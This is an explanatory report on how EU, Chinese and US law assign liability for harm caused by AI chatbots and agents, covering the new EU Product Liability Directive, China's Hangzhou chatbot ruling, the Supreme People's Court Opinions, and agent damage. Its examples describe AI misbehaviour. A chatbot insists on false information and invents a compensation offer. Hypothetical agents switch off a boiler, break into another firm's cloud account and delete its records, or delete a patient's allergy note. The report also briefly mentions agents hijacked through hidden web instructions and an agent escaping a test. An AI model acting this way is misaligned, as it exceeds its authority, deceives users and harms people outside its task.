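The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software among the products for which manufacturers are strictly liable, so European judges can mostly avoid the question Judge Conway had to decide, whether a chatbot is a product. Lawyers disputed whether the directive's 1985 predecessor covered software. The new rules cover products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text implied 10 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the date a day earlier.

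A directive sets out what the laws of the 27 member states must achieve, and each state then passes its own law to match, a step called transposition. States may not give victims more or less protection than this directive provides, except where it allows them a choice.

### What counts as a product

The directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret its binding articles, list AI systems as an example of software. They also state that the directive covers software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A company that offers its model only through a website therefore can't avoid liability by calling it a service.

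Information is not a product under the new directive, just as it was not under the old one. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

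A developer could cite this ruling in its defence if its chatbot gave harmful medical advice. The victim could reply that software which produces such advice is unsafe. The recitals support this argument, because under them a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts have not yet settled the question. It matters less for AI agents, which can cause harm through actions, such as deleting a file or switching off a boiler, rather than through advice.

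Products released before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules until the manufacturer substantially modifies them. An update counts as a substantial modification if it meets the threshold in product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, an update counts if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and also creates or increases a hazard. Because developers replace their models often, few popular AI products are likely to stay under the old rules for long.

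### Who is liable

Several companies can be liable for the same defective product:

- The manufacturer, which includes any company that sells the product under its own name. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a business that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries it causes.
- The maker of a defective component, such as the developer whose model runs inside that agent.
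- The importer, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, and the manufacturer's authorised representative, which is a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. A company that stores and ships products can be liable if there is neither.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it. A company that retrains an open-weight model to remove its safeguards could become a manufacturer in this way.
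- A distributor, if nobody higher up the chain in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name its supplier within a month of the victim's request.

The victim can collect the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. If a start-up goes bankrupt, its victims can claim compensation from the developer of the model it used. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the start-up's design or instructions, a defence that would have helped DuPont in the implant cases.

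The EU's AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative. This gives victims someone in Europe to sue, though the representative may have little money.

### When an AI system is defective

To decide whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect or the law requires, courts must consider the general public's expectations and the product's foreseeable uses, including misuse by children or inattentive adults. They must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after release and its effect on other products connected to it.

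A developer might argue that everybody knows AI agents make mistakes, so nobody can expect otherwise. The word "entitled" limits this argument, because people may be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect. But the word does not set an acceptable error rate, and judges may end up asking what a good developer could have achieved, much as they would in a negligence case.

The test still differs from US law in ways that affect developers' behavior. Many US states require the claimant to identify a safer alternative design, but the EU does not. Warnings protect manufacturers less, because listing everything that might go wrong does not make a defective product safe. A competitor's better product is not enough to prove a defect. Neither is the developer's own later update, so developers have one less reason to hesitate before improving a model.

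### Control over updates

For most products, the court considers what safety people could expect when the product went on the market. If the manufacturer kept control of the product afterwards, the court considers what they could expect when that control ended. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers normally keeps control throughout the model's life.

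Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. They cannot use this defence if the defect came from software under their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The European Union's directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a developer that stops issuing them may be liable for the resulting harm.

Suppose in 2028 criminals discover a new way to hijack an AI agent released in 2027. A fix would cost the developer €2 million and prevent €5 million of injuries and property damage. If liability depended only on how safe the agent was at release, the developer could argue that it was safe by the standards of 2027, and save €2 million by doing nothing. Under the directive, issuing the fix would save the developer a net €3 million if every victim claimed. The criminals' involvement doesn't reduce what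 the developer owes, although a victim's own carelessness can.

A company that publishes a model's files can't make users install a new version, and a manufacturer is not liable when the owner ignores an update that would have helped. The rule therefore gives companies some reason to give up control of their models, even though keeping control would let them repair faults. Publishing the files would not protect them from claims over defects present at release.

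Claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period.

### Winning without explaining the model

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Suppose a woman in Munich lets an AI agent run her heating while she is away in February 2027. The agent switches off the boiler during a hard frost, the pipes burst, and repairs cost €30,000. Neither she nor the developer knows why the agent did it. Her claim might proceed as follows:

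1. She presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a thermostat record showing the agent's command and a plumber's report. The court then orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, test results and complaints about similar incidents. The order must be proportionate, and the court can restrict access to trade secrets or require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form.
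2. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
3. If the developer does disclose it, she can argue that the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, which also creates a presumption of defect. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. The developer might reply that she had told the agent to reduce her energy bill.
4. If the malfunction was not obvious, she can argue that proving the defect is excessively difficult because of the technology. She doesn't have to explain how the model works, or why its workings make proof difficult. She then only has to show that a defect is likely, and a dozen similar complaints in the developer's files might be enough.
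5. Burst pipes are a typical result of switching off the heating in a frost, so once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage.
6. The developer can rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the boiler had already broken down.

The presumptions could considerably increase a developer's expected liability costs. In a hypothetical case where half of the victims who lose €30,000 sue and 30% of those who sue can prove their case, the developer's expected cost is €4,500 per victim. If the presumptions raise the success rate to 70%, the expected cost rises to €10,500. Nobody has measured the actual effect.

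The benefit to claimants will vary between countries. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so claimants there may gain little from only having to show that a defect is "likely". German judges normally have to be convinced, so the lower standard could help claimants much more in Germany. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the national laws, notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make the presumptions easier to obtain. It is unclear whether the directive allows this.

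Disclosure is a larger change in much of Europe than it would be in the United States, because many European courts have traditionally ordered little of it. Reed Smith also warns that in many member states, advice from a company's in-house lawyers is not protected from disclosure. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, national draft laws give courts different powers. Denmark's would let them order a company to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's would only let them decide how a company presents evidence it already has, and would rule out fines for disobedience.

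### Breaches of the AI Act

A claimant can also establish a presumption of defect by showing that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. A likely source of such requirements is the AI Act, which requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in certain medical devices, to keep logs, allow human oversight and be sufficiently accurate. The recitals to the liability directive mention products without the logging that the law requires, so a claimant whose case might otherwise fail for lack of a log could use its absence to establish the presumption.

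This route is mostly unavailable for now. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, changed the AI Act's timetable (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). The duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, failing to meet them is not a breach. An agent that manages home heating would probably not be high-risk anyway.

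Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a duty under the AI Act to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by agents, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the Commission found a breach, claimants would still have to persuade a court that this broad duty is a product safety requirement meant to prevent the damage they suffered.

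Complying with the AI Act does not protect a developer from liability, unless the law required the very feature that made the product defective.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk or state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. The test also covers the time when the product is under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that runs its own model has to follow new research for as long as it offers the model.

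The development risk defence covers defects that nobody could discover, but not known types of defect that nobody could prevent. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply it to an exploding mineral-water bottle because the industry knew that bottles sometimes exploded, even though the manufacturer could not have detected the flaw in that particular bottle. Developers know that hidden instructions on a web page can sometimes hijack an AI agent, and they can't reliably prevent it. On the court's reasoning, they could not use the defence for injuries caused that way.

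Strict liability partly answers Weil's worry that victims will lose negligence cases when no known precaution would have worked. A developer could still argue that a new kind of failure was undiscoverable. The outcome may depend on how specifically the court describes the defect, since it is well known that models behave unexpectedly, but nobody can list all the ways in advance.

Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the development-risk defence, or pass new ones that exclude it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it. Finland's draft law keeps the country's longstanding exclusion. Germany allows the defence except for genetically engineered products, and Hungary restricts it for medicines. Most of the other national laws and drafts that Inside Privacy examined keep the defence. A state could in principle exclude it for AI agents, but would first have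 to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion.

### Losses outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim, so a company can't use the directive to recover its losses. It does cover bystanders as well as customers, but only for certain types of damage:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Distress without a recognised condition |
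| Damage to property used privately, or for both private and work purposes | Damage to property used only for work, or to the defective product itself |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Loss of data used for work, even partly, and data leaks |
| Financial losses that follow from covered damage, such as lost wages | Pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination |

Under the EU's strict product liability rules, the family of a teenager who died after using a chatbot could claim compensation, but a person whose savings an AI agent sent to a fraudster could not. The rules therefore give developers much more reason to prevent injuries than to prevent theft.

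The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent program on a public site is normally not liable for its defects, but a business that builds the program into a product is. Software can be commercial even if nobody pays for it, for example if the supplier collects users' personal data for purposes beyond keeping the software secure and compatible. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian who builds his own software, suspects in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a free tool on a company's website would not qualify, but he isn't sure. It is similarly unclear whether the exemption covers open-weight models that large companies publish to attract customers.

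The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, so a European court can't follow Polinsky and Shavell's recommendation to multiply an award to make up for victims who never sued. National law determines whether compensation includes pain and suffering.

The directive is stricter than its predecessor in other respects. The 1985 directive let states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. States can no longer set such caps. Companies also can't exclude their liability to victims in their terms of service.

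### Small claims

The old rules excluded the first €500 of property damage. The new ones have no minimum, which matters for AI because one faulty update can cause thousands of small losses. Suppose an AI agent deletes the private files of 20,000 people and each spends €150 to recover them. The total loss is €3 million, but hardly anyone would sue over €150, particularly in countries where the loser pays the winner's legal costs.

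A separate EU law from 2020 requires every member state to let approved organisations, such as consumer groups, sue on behalf of many consumers at once, and the product liability directive leaves this option available. Member states can choose between opt-in systems, where consumers must join the case, and opt-out systems, where the case includes everyone who does not leave it. If 5% of the victims opted in, the developer would face a claim for €150,000. An opt-out case could cover nearly the whole €3 million, although people living in other countries would still have to opt in.

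Representative actions work best when one fault causes similar, easily documented losses. They are less useful when an agent harms each person differently, and they can't be used to claim for types of damage that the directive leaves out. The organisation bringing the case also has to fund it without punitive damages to help cover the costs.

### Late national laws

According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had completed transposition by late summer 2026. Germany has since joined them. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria published a draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

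| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Draft published in October | Austria |
| Early preparation in late summer | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress in late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

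The Netherlands and Slovakia were on course to pass their laws in the autumn, so the true total may be higher than four. Many other states looked likely to miss the deadline.

A victim generally can't rely on an untransposed directive in a claim against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't override a law that plainly conflicts with it. The victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. Delays should weaken developers' incentives less than the table suggests, because developers usually release the same model throughout the EU. The German law alone exposes them to claims in the EU's largest economy.

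### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to sue for negligence. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove without changing national definitions of fault or recoverable loss.

If an employer skips the human checks that the law requires for its AI recruitment system, and the system rejects a qualified applicant because of her ethnic origin, she would normally have to prove that skipping the checks led to her rejection. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the employer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system like this one, and presumed a breach of duty if the employer refused.

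The court would also have presumed that the employer's fault caused the system's decision if the applicant showed that the employer had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced the decision, and that the decision had harmed her. The employer could have rebutted this presumption, or prevented it from applying by showing that she had access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation herself. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

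The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc describes this as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela instead emphasized national governments' reluctance when he addressed the European Parliament in October 2026, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). He said that the Commission had supported the proposal but no agreement was in sight. He also pointed to the AI Act and the new product liability rules as partial substitutes.

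Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, objects that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims. He also says victims will still struggle to prove fault and causation when AI systems act autonomously. Socialist and Green members want the Commission to revive the proposal, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, thinks the AI Act is sufficient.

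National fault law therefore still has to cover careless users of AI systems, volunteers who publish software, and most financial losses. It may also have to cover accidents during testing, which *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) identifies as a growing concern. A manufacturer is not liable under the product rules if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. A developer could use this defence if its agent escaped from a test in California and damaged a European's computer.

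Fault laws vary widely between member states. France's civil code makes people pay for any damage they cause through their fault, which can include purely financial loss. Germany's general negligence rule covers injuries and damage to property but usually excludes purely financial loss. If a stranger's AI agent emptied someone's savings account because its developer had been careless, the victim might recover the money under French law but not under German law.

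## Fault-based liability for AI in China

In China, someone harmed by a chatbot usually has to prove that the company behind it was careless. This rule comes from the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021. China has not passed a general AI law, and it has no counterpart to the EU's rule that software is a product. In December 2025 a court in Hangzhou published a decision applying the Civil Code rule to a chatbot's false answer, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court made the rule the starting point for AI cases nationwide.

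### Three standards of liability

The Code has three standards of liability, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. The fault standard applies unless a statute provides for one of the other two.

| Standard | What the claimant must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Harm, causation and carelessness | A chatbot gives a false answer |
| Presumed fault | Harm and causation, but the defendant escapes if it shows that it was not at fault | A company misuses personal information |
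| No fault | Harm and causation and, for products, a defect | A car's brakes fail because of a defect |

A producer is strictly liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. The victim can claim from the producer or the seller, and whichever pays can recover the money from the one responsible for the defect. Under the Product Quality Law, a product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or property, or if it fails a national safety standard. The producer can use the development risk defence, as in most EU countries, but in China the defence depends only on what was known when the product went on sale.

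A producer that learns of a defect after the sale has to warn customers, stop selling the product and, if necessary, recall it. Article 1207 of the Code allows punitive damages if a company knowingly made or sold a defective product, or failed to take effective steps after discovering the defect, and someone died or suffered serious harm to their health. The Code sets no amount. China's consumer protection law limits punitive damages to twice the loss when a business knowingly supplies a consumer with a defective product, so the total can be three times the loss. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, tripling the total makes up for victims who never claim only if at least a third of harms lead to payment.

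### The chatbot that promised compensation

In the Hangzhou case, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to university and received false information about a campus, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. When he tried to correct the chatbot, it insisted that it was right. It then told him that he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

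The court held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person in China, so it cannot make a binding promise of its own. The chatbot was not the company's representative either. There was no evidence that the company had set it up to offer compensation, and the court thought a user could not reasonably rely on such an offer from a chatbot.

The court then chose fault liability over strict product liability, partly because the Interim Measures, China's main regulations for generative AI, treat these systems as services. It also reasoned that a chatbot's output has no stable quality that anyone could inspect against a standard. Chambers adds that the court did not consider the content especially dangerous and doubted that the provider could foresee or control it. The court also thought strict liability would burden providers and hold back innovation.

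Some of this reasoning is open to question. If nobody can test a system properly, that is arguably a reason to make its provider pay for the failures, since users are even less able to prevent them. The low-risk argument is convincing for campus information but would be much less so for medicine doses. However, the choice of standard may not have changed the result. The court emphasised that the user had suffered no actual harm, which he would have needed to prove under strict liability too.

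The court divided reasonable care into three duties:

- Content. Providers must review illegal and harmful content strictly. For ordinary mistakes, the Interim Measures require them to take effective steps to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee it. The court thought that checking every answer to every possible question was beyond the provider's technical ability.
- Warnings. Providers must tell users prominently that the answers come from an AI system and may be wrong. Questions about personal safety or property call for a further warning at the right moment.
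- Technical measures. Providers must use the industry's standard methods to make their systems at least as reliable as the market average. The court expects more from services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It had completed the security assessment and filing that the state requires, and it produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court therefore found that the company had taken reasonable care and dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed.

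The third duty gives developers a limited incentive to invest in safety. A provider that matches its competitors is safe from most claims over ordinary mistakes, so Weil's worry that negligence liability discourages new precautions applies especially to a standard based on the market average.

The higher standard for companionship apps could matter more. A Chinese parent in Megan Garcia's position would still have to prove fault, but could argue that the app lacked the extra protections the court expects of such services. CTILS notes that the courts have not yet decided what those protections are when a chatbot contributes to a death or psychological harm.

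Providers sometimes lose. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) mentions another case, in which a court held a provider liable after its AI generated fictitious criminal charges.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

The national guidance, 24 articles known as the Opinions, came out on 7 September 2026. The Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) includes the Chinese text. Article 3 directs courts to apply the fault standard to harm involving AI unless a statute provides otherwise. In deciding whether someone was at fault, and how seriously, they should weigh:

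- the setting in which people use the system, how autonomous it is, and how transparent the technology and the information about it are
- its potential risks and how widely the harm could spread
- what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm

The third item matters most for safety investment, because a developer can use its testing and safeguards as a defence and can lose the case if a claimant identifies a feasible safeguard that it left out.

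Sun Haoliang, a law professor writing in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), explains that the Opinions apply product liability to physical products that contain AI, such as self-driving cars. They normally apply fault liability to generative AI because it mainly produces information. Medical and financial AI services also stay under the fault standard, but their providers have to take more care.

Article 7 sets a more specific rule for chatbot output that defames people or invades their privacy. It is based on the safe harbour that Chinese law gives to websites hosting other people's posts. If the victim complains, with initial evidence and proof of identity, the provider must promptly take steps such as stopping the chatbot from generating the statement or blocking the prompts that produce it. A provider that fails to do so is liable. Si Yanli, a court official quoted by Lv (2026) in *China's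 Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, reasons that a provider cannot foresee every prompt or review every answer, but can act after a complaint.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells parents that a private tutor has a criminal record, and she loses 200,000 yuan of work before she finds out why. If the provider blocks the statement as soon as she complains, it will normally owe her nothing. This gives the provider a good reason to pay for a fast complaints team but much less reason to prevent the error. According to People's Court Daily, however, the judges who reviewed the draft did not rule out holding a provider liable without a complaint if it had ignored an obvious infringement.

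A victim who has to prove fault also needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it. Sun explains that a court can collect evidence itself, and that if a company withholds electronic records without good reason, the court can presume that the victim's claims about them are true. This presumption is similar to the EU's presumption of defect, but a victim in a fault case still has to show that the company was careless.

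Developers have to explain more in copyright cases. Li Jian, a senior judge quoted in Liu (2026), *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, says that the copyright owner must first show that the AI produced the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data sources, its training process and how the model operates. Developers therefore have a reason to keep good records of how they train their models, but mainly to defend themselves against publishers and artists.

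Zhao describes the Opinions as a judicial policy document that guides courts in applying existing law and carries considerable practical authority. They are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, a type of document that Chinese judges can cite as the legal basis of a judgment. A developer can expect judges to work through the factors in article 3 but cannot tell from them how much testing will be enough.

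### Assisted driving

A car is a product, so its maker can't avoid strict liability by calling it a service. Disclaimers also protect carmakers less than chatbot providers. Chambers describes a case in Huaihua, Hunan, about an electric car with automatic emergency braking. The buyer had relied on the seller's marketing and later found that the system had substantial limitations. The manual warned that the system only assisted the driver, but the court held that the system fell short of the safety consumers could reasonably expect and posed an unreasonable danger. In the Hangzhou case, by contrast, prominent warnings helped the chatbot's provider win.

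Drivers also remain responsible. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court released a guiding case about a man who had been drinking. According to a digest published with Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026), he switched on his car's assistance system, bypassed its safety checks and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car eventually stopped, blocking a road. Nobody was hurt, but a court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to detention and fined him 4,000 yuan.

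Chinese courts are supposed to refer to guiding cases when deciding similar cases, and a former judge quoted by the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor calls guiding cases "de facto binding". But this was a criminal case against a driver who had defeated the car's safeguards, so it does not protect a carmaker whose system fails while the driver is using it properly.

Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) reports that, under the Opinions, if a defect and the driver's carelessness both contribute to the same harm in a crash, the victim can claim against the driver and the manufacturer or seller at the same time. Under article 1172 of the Civil Code, each then pays according to its share of responsibility. Law professor Shen Weixing explained on CCTV News's *新闻1+1* (2026) that if a court can't determine the shares, it divides liability equally.

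Suppose a pedestrian suffers a loss of 1 million yuan, and the court attributes 40% to a defect in the car and 60% to the driver. The manufacturer pays 400,000 yuan. If neither the driver nor an insurer can pay the other 600,000, the pedestrian is not compensated for it. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer would owe the full million. A Chinese manufacturer that could prevent this crash for 500,000 yuan would save only 400,000 in damages, a net loss of 100,000.

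Crash victims have better evidence than most chatbot users. In the newspaper commentary *划清自动驾驶责任红线*, Zhou (2026) welcomes a provision that lets courts require manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over the car's record of events when the court needs it to establish the cause of a crash. Zhou complains that carmakers have tended to blame the driver for not taking over. The record may show whether the system gave the driver enough warning to take over, so manufacturers have a reason to improve the warnings.

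Manufacturers and sellers can also be liable to consumers for misleading claims about how automated a car is. The cheapest way to avoid this liability is to promise less, as with the American states' deception claims against OpenAI, but a driver who knows the system's limits may watch the road more carefully.

### Filing, assessment and content rules

Lawsuits probably cost Chinese chatbot providers very little. The user in Hangzhou asked for less than $1,500 and got nothing. Suppose a provider's careless financial advice costs 10,000 users 5,000 yuan each, or 50 million yuan in total. If 1% of them sue and 30% of those prove fault, the provider pays 150,000 yuan, or 0.3% of the harm. Punitive damages are unlikely to make up the difference, because article 1207 allows them only when a defective product kills or seriously injures someone. The Opinions support punitive damages for fraud by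 sellers who use AI to impersonate celebrities, but those claims are against the sellers.

Providers have much more to lose from regulators. A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Other rules prohibit certain content and require AI-generated material to be labelled. The authorities can suspend a service if a breach is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. A suspension would cost a large provider far more than the 150,000 yuan in the example.

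These rules require spending before release. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90% in sampled tests. Regulation therefore probably drives more safety work in China than lawsuits do, although nobody appears to have measured either effect.

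The safety work may not protect users from injury, because much of the testing concerns political and other prohibited content. A model that reliably refuses political questions can still give dangerous medical advice. Regulators can also change their priorities, whereas a victim can sue over a type of harm no official has anticipated.

Compliance also helps providers in court. The Hangzhou court counted the provider's filing and security assessment as evidence of care, so the same spending can satisfy the regulator and defeat a lawsuit. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, advises providers to keep incident logs, old versions of their warnings and records of how they handled complaints. Good incident logs may help a company find faults, but old warnings are mostly useful for its legal defense.

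Some copyright cases suggest that cheap precautions can be enough to avoid liability. In a Shanghai case described in Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the court held a user liable for infringement but cleared the AI platform because it had a complaint mechanism and its user agreement covered intellectual property. Platforms have lost when they were more involved, as in a case Liang describes where the platform let users upload pictures of the Japanese character Ultraman to train models that produced lookalikes. Chinese courts have not settled on one approach. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) describes one in which liability depends on the provider's fault, involvement and control over prompts and output.

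### Arguments over the fault standard

The Supreme People's Court said it chose fault-based liability to avoid overburdening an industry at an early stage, which fits the Opinions' stated aim of helping that industry grow. Cheng (2026) argues in a Beijing News commentary, *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, that strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large companies. The Opinions allow courts to clear a developer of liability if it gives away open-source code and publicly explains the code's functions and safety risks. This exemption reduces victims' compensation little when the developer is a volunteer with no money, but more when a large company publishes a model free of charge. However, it also gives that company a reason to disclose the risks it knows about.

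In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (2026), Hong Wu argues that calling an AI activity "high-risk" does not justify strict liability, and that the fault standard lets courts look closely at what each party did. Wu also opposes presuming fault too widely, and would instead help victims through transparency duties and rules on disclosing evidence. A provider could still be liable when a user's conduct directly caused the harm. Wu would exempt open-source systems only if they were non-commercial and fully open, even though openness may increase misuse.

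This argument depends heavily on disclosure. If victims can see a developer's test results and complaints, they may be able to prove fault often enough to influence what the developer does. Otherwise, the fault standard mostly protects developers. Cheng supports the Opinions but accepts that the value of their evidence rules will depend on how courts use them, and wonders whether carmakers will hand over complete and truthful records after a crash.

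Fang (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, also welcomes the Opinions in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* but thinks some rules are still hard to apply. Fang says it remains unclear what standard courts should use to find fault and how far the exemptions for open and closed models extend. Under the factors in article 3, for example, a court could decide that a highly autonomous system needed stronger safeguards, or that its developer could not have prevented what it did. Until there are more judgments, a developer can't easily tell which precautions would protect it from liability, and may choose the ones that regulators already require.

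Fang offers only mild criticism and does not challenge the choice of fault-based liability. The criticism appeared in Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, which would be unlikely to publish a more fundamental attack on the court's policy.

The distinction between physical products and generative AI may prove harder to defend. Sun justifies it by arguing that generative AI does not directly cause physical harm. That is true of a chatbot that gives wrong information about a campus, but an AI agent can switch off a boiler or delete a company's files. Someone harmed by such an action would have a better argument for strict liability than the user in Hangzhou did.

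## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm

A person can ignore a chatbot's advice, but someone who sets an AI agent to work may learn what it did only afterwards. The agent may take a harmful action that nobody ordered. The company running it has often bought the model from one business and rented computers from another, and the victim may have no dealings with any of them. The loss is often money or data, which negligence law protects less well than people's bodies and physical property.

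### One deletion under three legal systems

Suppose a furniture retailer builds an agent on a developer's model and tells it to delete duplicate orders from the retailer's account on a shared cloud platform. The agent also finds a way into the account of a wholesaler that has never dealt with the retailer, and deletes the wholesaler's records. The wholesaler loses €2 million because it has to rebuild the records and misses deliveries.

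In the United States, the claim could fail under the rule against compensating pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock had carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the Supreme Court refused compensation to a company that had hired the ship and lost the use of it. A court could likewise refuse to compensate the wholesaler if it saw the records as information rather than property. If it treated the deletion as damage to the wholesaler's property, the missed deliveries would follow from that damage and the claim could go ahead. The wholesaler would then have to prove that the retailer or the developer was careless.

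The wholesaler can't claim under the EU's product liability directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for work, so it would have to rely on national fault law. A French court could compensate it for purely financial loss, but a German court would first have to decide whether wiping the records counts as property damage. That is easier to argue if the wholesaler owned the drive that held them than if it rented space on a server.

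In China the wholesaler would also have to prove fault, but the type of loss would probably matter less, because the Civil Code's fault rule protects civil rights and interests in general. The parties would dispute whether the retailer should have let the agent delete anything without approval, and whether the developer could have trained the agent to stay out of other people's accounts. If a court put 70% of the blame on the retailer and 30% on the developer, they would pay €1.4 million and €600,000 respectively.

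If the agent wiped a family's photographs instead, EU law would not require the family to prove carelessness, because the directive covers private data. The family could claim from the developer or from the retailer, which counts as a manufacturer even if it built the agent only for its own use. The payment might be small, since photographs have little market value and a free backup could eliminate the loss. An American court would probably still refuse the claim, because negligence law rarely compensates distress on its own. A Chinese court would still ask about fault. The Civil Code allows compensation for serious distress when someone destroys an object of personal significance deliberately or through gross negligence, but the family would have to persuade the court that digital files count as such objects.

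In the United States, liability is different when the harm is a physical injury. Suppose the agent deletes a clinic's note that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and she has a severe reaction to the drug. She can sue for negligence because the general duty to avoid causing physical injury applies. She might also bring a product liability claim against the developer, which sold its model, but not against the retailer, which only used its agent.

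| What the agent destroys | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's business records | Probably no claim, unless the court sees damaged property | No claim under the directive; national fault law varies | Claim if the firm proves fault |
| A family's photographs | Probably no claim | Strict liability | Claim if the family proves fault |
| An allergy record, which leads to an injury | Claim if the patient proves negligence, or a defect if the model is a product | Strict liability | Claim if the patient proves fault; strict liability is arguable |

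The same model flaw causes all three losses. A developer that considered only its expected liability in Europe might protect family photographs better than far more valuable business records.

### Blaming the agent

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither company could therefore defend itself there by saying that nobody told the agent to enter the wholesaler's account.

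AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new claim. The wholesaler would still need to show a duty, carelessness and a loss that the law recognises. The companies could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was more to blame. A developer might say that no reasonable tester would have expected the agent to break into a stranger's account, which is close to the removed defence that the agent acted by itself. This argument becomes less convincing each time another agent does something similar.

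### Treating the agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. If a human assistant had broken into the wholesaler's account while tidying up the retailer's orders, the retailer might well have to pay. Some scholars, including Lior, would extend this rule to AI agents.

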